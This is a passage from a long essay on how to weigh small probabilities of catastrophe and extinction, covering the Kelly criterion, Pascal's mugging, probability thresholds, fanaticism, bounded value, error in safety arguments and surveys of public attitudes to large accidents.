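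In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain why the disagreement does not fade over time. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) Suppose a gambler bets half their current money on each of 1,000 tosses of the 75% coin. They will almost certainly win close to 75% of the bets, but nearly all of their average final wealth comes from runs in which they win about 90%. A person who wants the most money on average must therefore plan for those very unlikely runs, while a person who greatly fears ruin must plan for unusually bad ones. Eden and colleagues apply the same mathematics to populations, where ruin means extinction, and take no position on whether people ought to care about such events.

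Constantin thinks the choice depends on whether vanishingly improbable outcomes should dominate a decision. If they should not, she favours Kelly. This is a reasonable objection to the Earth game, where all the value comes from one lucky streak. But it does not count against option A, where the improbable outcome is the disaster. Someone who habitually ignores one-in-a-million outcomes will choose A over the certain 8,200 deaths.

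### When staking everything is right

The forum essay *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes a town in which all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite. The town has one gold coin, which buys a cure for one resident, picked at random. The pharmacist also offers double-or-nothing bets with a 51% chance of winning. Each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living if the town buys the cure at once, and a 1 in 840 chance if it stakes everything ten times in a row.

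Every resident who wants to live should prefer the ten bets, even though the whole town will then almost certainly die. The town could do better with thousands of rounds and smaller stakes, but if the pharmacist allows only ten rounds, no strategy beats staking everything. The residents' unanimous preference is the same kind that supports Harsanyi's theorem, and it means that "never stake everything" cannot be a general principle of rational choice.

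The people who run the risk in the town may also gain from it, whereas in Cowen's game the people on the existing Earth risk their lives so that other people can exist. The essay's author would refuse to play, because creating a life does not fully make up for destroying one, and because nobody should impose such a gamble on a world that would reject it. The author then imagines an even chance of a million Earths, which 60% of people have voted to accept, and admits to having no objections left. The strongest reasons against Cowen's game concern the value of new lives and the consent of existing people, neither of which Kelly's mathematics addresses.

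### The logarithm of zero

The Kelly rule also has trouble with any risk of total loss because, taken literally, it forbids every such risk, however small and whatever the benefit. The rule values wealth by its logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so losing everything has a value of minus infinity. Multiplying that by even a tiny probability still gives minus infinity.

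Alexander doesn't accept this. He writes that the first vaccination might have had a 0.000000001% chance of producing a pathogen that killed everyone, and he doesn't think people should have refused the vaccination. With today's population, that risk would be about 0.08 expected deaths. He also finds it depressing to imagine a world that never attempts AI and dies of something else a century or two later. But once he allows some risks of extinction, he needs a way to decide which ones are small enough, and the Kelly rule doesn't provide one.

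Valuing an outcome by the logarithm of the number of survivors has the same two faults as maximin. It ranks the certain death of all but one person above any chance of extinction, and it cannot rank options that all carry some risk of extinction.

One repair is to treat extinction as if it left a single survivor. The break-even probability for a million certain deaths is then about 5 in a million, 23 times lower than if we simply counted deaths. Assuming 1,000 survivors instead raises it to about 8 in a million, so the exact number assumed makes little difference. This version permits the vaccination, but it has become just another way to give larger losses extra weight. The logarithm is also a strange scale for lives, since it makes a fall from 8.2 billion people to 4.1 billion exactly as bad as a fall from two people to one.

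Kelly's gambler can avoid ruin because they choose how much to stake. If a bet has a 99.9% chance of doubling the money staked, the rule is to stake 99.8% of their money and keep 0.2%. For humanity, keeping 0.2% would mean having about 16 million people whom the danger could not reach. If nobody can be kept out of reach, we can only choose whether to take the gamble, and it is more useful to ask how likely the disaster is and how often we will run the risk.

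### Small risks taken many times

If humanity takes n independent risks of extinction, each with probability p, its chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to about half after 700 risks if p is one in a thousand, and after roughly 693,000 if p is one in a million.

Compounding is a strong argument against option A, the shared risk, only for those who also value the generations that extinction would prevent. Suppose the world chooses A a million times, or chooses option B a million times with births replacing the dead in between. Humanity has a 37% chance of surviving the As and is certain to survive the Bs. But the Bs kill 8.2 billion people in total, while the expected deaths from the As are only about 5.2 billion, because extinction can happen only once. Someone who counts only deaths would therefore still choose the As.

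The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. If a collider's risk comes from our ignorance about whether dangerous strangelets can exist, running it again may add very little risk. The collisions may be harmless every time, and if they are very dangerous, the disaster will probably happen in the first few runs. The formula better fits a series of new technologies, each with its own way of going wrong.

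The argument from repeated gambles is therefore useful mainly as advice about what to evaluate. A government that approves one technology with a one-in-a-thousand risk usually does so under a standard it will apply again, and it should judge that standard by its results over all those uses. For instance, a limit of 1% on the total risk would allow a risk of about 1.4 in 100,000 for each of 700 decisions. Maximizing expected value leads to the same conclusion, as long as the calculation covers the whole series and counts the future that each risk endangers.

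One reader of Alexander's essay argued that because AI research is many separate projects, the Kelly rule supports doing a little, seeing how it goes and then doing more. This staged approach is sensible when early failures are survivable and give warning of later ones, but it offers no protection if the first serious failure destroys the world.

### The risk of refusing

Another reader objected that refusing a technology altogether is itself a 100% bet. This overstates the case, because refusal, unlike extinction, is often reversible. But refusal still leaves humanity exposed to other dangers it already faces.

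Suppose these dangers amount to a 1% risk of extinction per century. A new technology would permanently halve that risk, but introducing it carries a one-time 5% risk of extinction. A rule against staking everything would forbid the technology, even though it would raise humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries from 37% to 58%. In the constant-risk model that Thorstad uses, it would also raise the expected length of humanity's future from 99 centuries to 189.

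Refusing still gives better odds of survival for about the first thousand years, because the 5% risk comes at once and the benefit builds up slowly. A society might also do better to wait and make the technology safer. A century's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the one-time risk from 5% to 3%, because the extra century at the higher background risk would lower the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point. Waiting would only add to the total danger if it didn't reduce the one-time risk.

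## The case for setting very small probabilities aside

Anyone who counts every chance of extinction, however small, seems to have no grounds for dismissing wild warnings. Some philosophers therefore hold that a probability can be so small that we should ignore it, whatever is at stake.

### Pascal's mugging

The usual example comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes a version in which a stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But if you think there is even one chance in 10 quadrillion that the promise is true, the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is easily worth the money.

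The stranger can offset greater doubt by raising the offer. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few symbols are enough to write down an enormous number. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes. Common formal versions of Occam's razor base a hypothesis's probability on how long it takes to state, so a slightly longer promise is only slightly less probable but can be vastly more valuable. A threat works as well as a promise, because someone who minimizes expected deaths has to pay if the stranger threatens to kill enough people.

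You can refuse the mugger without ignoring small probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that if a vast number of people exist, very few of them can control the fate of all the others, so the chance that you are one of those few shrinks as the number grows. This does not answer Kosonen's version, in which the reward is only a longer life for you. Hiller and Hasan argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that we can discount a tiny chance if many similar chances offset it. For all you know, some other being will reward you for keeping the money. This reply works only if nothing suggests that one choice is more dangerous than the other. Physicists could describe how running a collider might destroy the Earth, but nobody described a similar way that leaving it off might do so.

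### Where to put the threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who always maximize expected utility will, in some situations, very likely end up needlessly poor and close to death. He would therefore treat very small probabilities as zero, regardless of the stakes.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had proposed setting very small probabilities aside in 1714, to explain why nobody would pay much to play what is now called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

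The French scholars Buffon and Condorcet later suggested specific thresholds, as Monton has done more recently:

| Author | Threshold | Basis | Option A (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | Ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day | Ignored |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Chance of about 50 tails in a row | Counted in full |

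Monton thinks the threshold is a matter of personal judgement, within reason, but the choice matters a lot. With Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, option A is the best of the three, and the bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk from RHIC can be ignored. This fits De Rújula's objection to multiplying that bound. With Monton's threshold, the risks from option A and RHIC both count in full, so his rule is a reason to refuse the mugger but not to ignore either of these risks.

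The two older thresholds are based on one person's chance of dying on a given day, and they are a poor guide to risks that involve more people or longer periods. A 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies means 820,000 expected deaths. Even for one person, a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 3.6% over a year.

### Splitting one risk and adding up many

Whether a threshold excludes a risk can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a new technology has a 5-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The risk is above the threshold, so all 41,000 expected deaths count. But if the technology could go wrong in ten ways, each with a chance of one in 2 million, we could list ten separate disasters. Each is below the threshold, so none of the expected deaths count.

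Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if they are equally good. The ten disasters then count as one, since each kills everyone. But the same problem arises when outcomes differ slightly in how good they are. Suppose a pandemic will kill between one and two billion people, with every exact death toll equally likely. Each toll has a probability of about one in a billion, so someone following the rule would ignore every possible outcome, even though at least a billion people are certain to die.

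Risks that each person ignores can also add up to a near certainty that someone is harmed. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone at a celebration fires into the air. Suppose that the bullet has a 1-in-20,000 chance of hitting each of the 18,000 people in a square, and so a 90% chance of hitting one of them. If everyone uses Buffon's threshold, each person can ignore the danger to themselves and enjoy the excitement, so everyone favours the shot. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities must give up the principle, used in Harsanyi's theorem, that a planner should follow unanimous preferences.

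Her other example is an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. Suppose 100,000 defence stations can fire at it, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping it. If they all fire, they have a better than 99% chance of succeeding. But if firing has a small downside and every operator treats their own chance as zero, nobody fires. The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together. Whether an operator should fire would then depend on how many other stations there are. An operator with 99,999 colleagues should fire, but a lone operator should not, even though nobody else could stop the asteroid.

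A natural response is to apply the threshold to a lifetime of choices instead of each one. The forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses cycling, which carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death per 35 miles. With Buffon's threshold, a cyclist would never wear a helmet for the sake of one trip. But riding 35 miles a week for 40 years carries a risk of about 1 in 500, well above the threshold. This solves the problem for one person but not for many. If everyone on Earth took a lifetime risk just below 1 in 10,000, about 820,000 people would die. To take those deaths into account, we would have to add up risks across people as well, which brings back Stefánsson's problem of having to evaluate every policy and product together.

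### More careful rules

Kosonen examines several ways to make the idea precise. The simplest is to drop every outcome below the threshold and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This can favour an option that is plainly worse. Her example uses money, but it works equally well with deaths. Let the threshold be 3%, and compare two plans:

| Deaths | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
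| 0 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

Plan 2 is worse, because it shifts some probability from 10 deaths to 100. The chance of 100 deaths is below the threshold in both plans, so we drop that outcome and scale up the remaining probabilities. Plan 1 then has 5.05 expected deaths and plan 2 has exactly 5, so the rule favours plan 2.

A better rule considers the chance of each death toll or a worse one. If that chance is below the threshold, we replace the toll with the highest one whose chance is not. In the example, both plans have a 51% chance of at least 10 deaths, and the chance of 100 is below the threshold, so both score 5.1. We then break the tie by ordinary expected deaths, which are lower for plan 1. Kosonen calls this method *stochastic discounting*. It also handles the pandemic correctly, because the chance of at least a billion deaths is 100%.

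The method has two versions, which can give different answers about extinction. Suppose humanity already has a 1% chance of dying out this century, and a new technology would add one in a billion. The first version applies the threshold to the total chance of an outcome this bad from any cause. That chance is far above the threshold, so the added risk counts in full. The second applies the threshold only to what the technology changes compared with doing nothing, so the added risk doesn't count. Kosonen thinks the second version better fits the motive for ignoring small probabilities, but it would also let a government add a billion such risks one at a time.

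Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore an event because it is improbable also ignore how improbable it is and how much harm it would do. A government that ignored risks below one in a million would not spend a dollar to cut a risk of extinction from one in 2 million to one in 2 trillion.

Kosonen suspects that the hardest problem concerns choices made in stages. Suppose a valley has a 1-in-1,000 chance of extreme rain this year, and if the rain comes, the dam above it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of bursting. Before the rain, the chance of a burst is therefore 1 in 10 million. Residents who ignore chances below 1 in a million ignore this one, and regard a future evacuation as pure waste. Once the rain starts, the chance is 1 in 10,000 and they will want to leave. Since they can foresee this, they would pay in dry weather to make an evacuation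 impossible.

### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is so hard to find a good rule. Imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and you keep accepting further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After n trades, you have a probability of 0.999ⁿ of living another 10ⁿ years. After 50,000 trades, your chance of living any longer is less than one in 10²¹.

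Each trade looked excellent, because it multiplied the reward by ten and barely reduced the probability. But the whole series exchanged a year of life for almost nothing. There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness.** The last ticket really is better than the first. In general, a large enough reward makes even the tiniest chance of it better than any certain good.
- **Timidity.** One of the trades is not worth making. At some point, a slight fall in probability matters more than any increase in the reward, however large.
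- **Intransitivity.** Every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

The only possible responses are to accept timidity, accept recklessness, or deny that "better than" is transitive. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the reward can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Repeating this trade enough times leads from a sure thing to a gamble with any probability above zero. If "better than" is also transitive, that gamble is better than the sure thing, as recklessness claims.

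Other writers call recklessness *fanaticism*. Its counterpart for harms is the view that, for any certain harm, a tiny chance of a large enough disaster is worse. This matters little if only present people count. At most 8.2 billion people can die, so someone who minimizes expected deaths would not sacrifice even one life to remove a risk of extinction below one in 8.2 billion. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the threshold falls to about one in 10¹⁶, and with Bostrom's largest figure it falls to one in 10⁵². The argument for protecting the future therefore comes closer to fanaticism as the number of future lives at stake grows.

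Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is a form of timidity. If your threshold is one in a million, you accept the first 13,808 trades and refuse the next. You are still almost certain to die that night, and the trade you refuse is no worse than those you accepted. For harms, the same threshold makes a 1.01-in-a-million chance that one person dies worse than a 0.99-in-a-million chance that everyone does. Beckstead and Thomas do not think this is tenable. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

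Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A new mechanism would save 10,000 lives, but one time in a hundred it would partly fail and save only 999. That is clearly an improvement. So is a further change that raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a partial failure saves nobody, and there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. Anyone who thinks a 9.9% chance of saving lives is never better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000, however many lives are at stake, has to reject one of these improvements.

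Fanaticism has serious problems too. For anyone who accepts it, a gamble like the St Petersburg game can be better than each of its possible results, so whatever they won, they would swap it for another turn. They would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that is nearly sure infinite value is impossible, but spends almost everything searching for it instead of building a utopia. Rejecting transitivity permits circular preferences, like those in Stefánsson's example of a thousand projects.

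### A defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Kosonen sets out a simple argument of this kind based on two principles. Under *stochastic dominance*, one option is worse than another if, for every death toll, it is at least as likely to reach or exceed that number, and for some death tolls it is more likely to. Under *separability*, events that are far away and beyond our influence should not affect which option is better. Kosonen's argument also relies on the assumption that only the total number of deaths matters, wherever they happen.

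Suppose we must choose between one certain death and a gamble that has a 10% chance of killing 11 people and otherwise kills nobody. People may also die on a distant planet that we cannot affect. There is a 10% chance that nobody dies there, in exactly the cases where our gamble would go wrong, and a 9% chance of each number of deaths from 1 to 10. The table shows the combined death toll.

| Total deaths | With the certain death | With the gamble |
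|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 to 10 | 9% for each number | 9% for each number |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble shifts a 1% probability from the outcome with 1 death to the outcome with 11, so it is worse by stochastic dominance. Separability means that the distant planet makes no difference to the comparison, so the gamble must also be worse when the planet is left out.

The same reasoning works for any probability, if the distant planet's possible losses are large enough. It implies that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 deaths is worse than one certain death. If we multiply both numbers of deaths by 8,200, a one-in-a-million chance of losing slightly more people than live on Earth is worse than 8,200 certain deaths. The argument reaches nearly the same conclusion as comparing expected deaths, without assuming that we should multiply probabilities by numbers of deaths.

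In Wilkinson's own version, the distant events are independent of our gamble. This puts people who accept stochastic dominance but reject fanaticism in an odd position. While they are uncertain about the distant events, they must regard the gamble as worse. Yet they know that learning the truth about those events, whatever it was, would change their minds, unless they let distant facts that they cannot change affect their choice.

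Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found a weakness in such arguments. Stochastic dominance and separability contradict each other when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose one St Petersburg game saves 2, 4, 8, ... lives, and a slightly worse game saves 1, 3, 7, ... lives. Separability implies that playing the better game both here and on the distant planet is better than playing the worse one in both places. But we can link the coin tosses so that the two worse games together always save as many lives as the two better ones. Kosonen sees no reason to trust separability in simple cases if it fails in general, and considers the debate inconclusive. Still, the example with 11 deaths involves no infinite game, and it is hard to say which of its steps is wrong.

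### A limit on how bad things can get

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit value, so that no outcome is more than a certain amount better or worse than another. Suppose no disaster can be more than M times as bad as one death. A probability p of disaster then has an expected harm of at most pM. If L is small enough for each death to count almost fully, that probability of disaster cannot outweigh L certain deaths unless p is at least L/M. If M is one trillion, a million certain deaths are worse than any disaster with a chance below one in a million, however many future lives the disaster would prevent. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to have limits.

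The difficulty is that each additional harm must count for less as the total approaches the limit. Kosonen imagines a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, a large number of people will have unhappy lives if the coin lands heads, and one person gets a lollipop if it lands tails. In the second, far more people will have unhappy lives on heads, and two people get lollipops on tails. If the harm in the first toss is already close to the limit, the extra unhappy lives hardly count, and the second lollipop can make the second toss the better choice.

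A limit on how good outcomes can be causes similar trouble. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world could already be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would add very little value.

Limits on badness also work against catastrophe aversion, because they make later deaths count for less and so favour the option with more spread.

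### When the calculation may be wrong

A person can reject every threshold and still doubt that a reported probability is as small as it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument, and write P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. Then

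P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, we think the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. This brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster would kill everyone now alive, the expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 8,200.

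One in a thousand is not an unusually high rate of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Dar and colleagues' argument about RHIC has around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in the argument would be about 0.3%.

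*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a later case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. This is far below any threshold in the table above. But the chance that the reasoning behind the number is wrong must be much greater than 10⁻⁴⁰, so anyone who uses a threshold should apply it only after allowing for that chance.

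Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the new collider would have to be to meet a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this kind had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had justified a number that low. They praised the physicists for using several arguments, each of which would still hold if the others failed. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that such black holes are harmless. If they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars suggests that the black holes would consume the Earth very slowly.

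The correction depends heavily on how likely disaster is if the argument fails, and that probability is usually a guess. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes the correction negligible. A flaw in a safety argument does not by itself show that danger exists. Ord and colleagues agree that errors in general could go either way, but they expect that allowing for error will raise extremely small estimates, because almost any alternative figure is higher.

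That is reasonable for an estimate that comes from an argument for safety, but other small figures may be far too high. The bounds for RHIC, for example, were upper limits, and the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion has no calculation behind it. Bias can also push estimates in either direction, since defenders of a project hope to find that it is safe and protesters hope to find that it is dangerous.

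The formula also does not forbid every action that we cannot prove safe. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Hiller and Hasan make a similar argument about the mugger.

### Risks of several percent

People sometimes call any argument with a low probability and high stakes a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on the paradox, criticizes this loose use. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison for artificial intelligence, arguing that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. A 5% chance that everyone dies is 500 times Buffon's threshold, and none of the proposed thresholds would let us ignore it. Critics may have good reasons to think that 5% is too high, but those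 reasons have to come from evidence about the danger.

Doubts about the argument also have less effect on a probability as large as 5%. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind it is worthless and the danger does not exist, the risk is still 2.5%, or 205 million expected deaths.

Even when a risk is large, each person may have only a tiny chance of preventing it. If a donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the disaster, a donor with Buffon's threshold would ignore that chance, just as the operators at the asteroid stations ignored theirs. But the donation would save about eight lives in expectation.

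## Whether many deaths together are worse than the same number apart

Giving worse outcomes extra weight favours options B and C, where almost everyone is sure to survive, over option A, where one chance event decides everyone's fate. For someone who gives no weight to future lives, this extra weight makes sense only if many people dying together is worse than the same number dying apart. In everyday cases, dying together is sometimes worse and sometimes better.

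### The family and the president

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft. One aircraft is defective, and nobody knows which. In the passage that Rheinberger and Treich quote, he advised the family to fly together. They would then have a one-in-four chance of all dying, and otherwise all would live. If each took a different aircraft, exactly one would die and the other three would grieve. Either way, each person has a one-in-four chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one.

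The US President and Vice President, by contrast, fly separately because the country needs at least one of them. The Vice President can replace the President in a way that no member of a family can replace another. For both the family and the country, the best arrangement depends on how the deaths would affect the survivors.

Both considerations apply to extinction. Option B leaves the families of 8,200 people in mourning, while option A leaves no mourners whether or not the world is destroyed. But A could leave nobody to continue humanity. Bereavement is the weaker consideration for anyone who values future generations. Even if the grief after each death were as bad as the death itself, B would be only twice as bad as A, whereas counting future lives can make A a million times worse.

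### Fairness and spread

Many people who dislike catastrophes also want risks to be shared fairly. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that these two aims conflict. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Ben is safe, so exactly one person dies. It would be fairer to give each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does.

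The same thing happens with smaller inequalities. Let Ann's risk be p + e and Ben's p − e, and let the two risks be independent. The chance that both die is

(p + e)(p − e) = p² − e²,

and the chance that neither dies is (1 − p)² − e². Making the risks equal sets e to zero. This raises the chance of each extreme by e² and lowers the chance of exactly one death by 2e², so it is a mean-preserving spread. A planner who cares only about the number of deaths, and who still prefers the equal risks, must therefore think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse planner thinks they are at least twice as bad.

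The conflict depends on the risks being independent. A fair lottery that picks either Ann or Ben gives them equal risks and always kills exactly one person, just as option B does for the whole world. So someone can have both fairness and less spread if they control how the deaths are correlated. Governments rarely have that control. They can decide who gets a vaccine, for example, but they cannot make a disease kill exactly one of two people.

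| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Chance that both die | Chance that only one dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is the victim | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Lottery between them | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Separate risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Shared risk | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Fairness can apply to outcomes as well as chances, a distinction that Keeney and Winkler drew in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985). The lottery gives Ann and Ben the same chance of dying, but it leaves one alive and the other dead. Only the shared risk guarantees that they end up equal, and it has the widest spread in the number of deaths. Changing how the risks are correlated can't remove this conflict between equal outcomes and a narrow spread, because outcomes are most equal when either everybody dies or nobody does.

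In 2010 the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a measure that gives weight to this kind of equality. It rates an outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. Suppose life is worth 1 and death 0, and we find this level by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. In the lottery, one of two people dies, so the average is ½ and the outcome is worth ¼. The shared risk, an even chance of 1 or 0, is worth ½. By the same calculation, option B is about twice as bad as option A. This seems to give equality too much weight. If everyone had the same chance in a fair lottery, it is unclear what complaint the losers have against the survivors, or how it would help the losers if the survivors had died too.

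### Surveys about large accidents

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept the toll of many small accidents more readily than that of rare, severe ones. Most later surveys contradict this. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. People leaned towards the option with the wider spread in the possible number of deaths in 13 of them and the other way in three, while the remaining three were mixed.

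One of the 13 comes from *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), by Slovic and colleagues. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. When asked to compare 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident with the same number in separate accidents, 20% agreed that the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to use a safety budget, 23% preferred to use it against large accidents. The comparison of deaths is an unusually direct test of whether deaths are worse together, because the number of deaths is fixed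 and respondents don't have to weigh probabilities.

An earlier study, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), found the opposite. It compared the certain death of one unidentified person out of 100 with a separate 1-in-100 risk of death for each of them, and 100 of its 118 subjects chose the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of their 53 subjects chose the separate risks. We can't learn much about catastrophes from either result, because the chance that the separate risks kill all 100 people is only one in 10²⁰⁰. They have a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing two or more.

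Keller and Sarin also described an island where 100 people may catch a fatal disease and there is too little serum to protect them fully. A health officer can give everyone the same dose, which leaves each person with a separate 10% risk of death. Or the officer can give a double dose to the 50 people in the north, which leaves them with a 5% risk, and nothing to the 50 in the south, who then have a 15% risk. Both plans have ten expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 subjects chose equal doses.

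The number of deaths has more spread with equal doses, as Keeney's result implies, but the difference is tiny. The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, so it is hard to believe that anybody chose on that basis. The subjects also said which plan was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. The study is good evidence that people want to share risks equally, but it hardly tests their attitude to spread.

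Rheinberger tried to measure that attitude in 2010 by asking people to choose between road-safety policies that differed in the frequency of accidents and the number of deaths. In terms of the earlier formula, where the harm of an accident is d^g, he estimated g at 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts as about 4.5 accidents that kill one. The subjects told him afterwards that they blamed the authorities for repeated small accidents but considered a rare large one bad luck, so the low exponent may partly reflect blame.

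Applied to the whole world, an exponent of 0.84 would make option A only about a ninth as bad as option B. But the accidents in Rheinberger's study involved one to six deaths a year, so this extrapolates the estimate across nine orders of magnitude. Most of the other studies concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths. Sunstein's went up to 200 million, and its subjects also leaned towards the option with the more variable death toll. But a study of nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths found catastrophe aversion, as did one of 22 senior French officials, who may have been thinking of their own responsibility for local safety.

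### Wording and numbing

The answers also change with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked subjects about a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One programme was certain to save 200 of them. Another had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of subjects chose the certain programme. When the same programmes were described as a certain 400 deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

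In 2001 Druckman tried to remove the effect by stating both the deaths and the survivors for each programme. With this wording, 43% of subjects chose the certain programme, compared with 68% when only survivors were mentioned and 23% when only deaths were. Most surveys about accidents mention only deaths, which makes people favour gambles. With a neutral wording, the 13 results might have been much closer to an even split.

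Another explanation is that people cannot feel the difference between large numbers. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that saving a given number of lives seemed less valuable to people when more lives were at risk, an effect they called psychophysical numbing. Someone who reacts this way may feel that 1,000 deaths are less than ten times as bad as 100. They would then favour the option with more spread-out outcomes without believing that the later victims matter less, and they might well change their mind if someone pointed this out.

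People may also mind a loss less when others suffer it too. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) cites research in which people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the earthquake was described as hitting their whole community. One possible reason is that they expect others to help, but that reason would not apply to a disaster that leaves nobody able to help.

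These findings undermine the claim that governments should be catastrophe averse because the public is. However, they are a poor basis for a policy on extinction, and they do not show that the public would be wrong to want more caution about much larger disasters.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. They compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Subjects who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers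 counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

They also tried four other versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded subjects to think about the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would have a long and wonderful future unless it died out, even if 80% of people were killed first. The table shows the share of subjects who found extinction uniquely bad.

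| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
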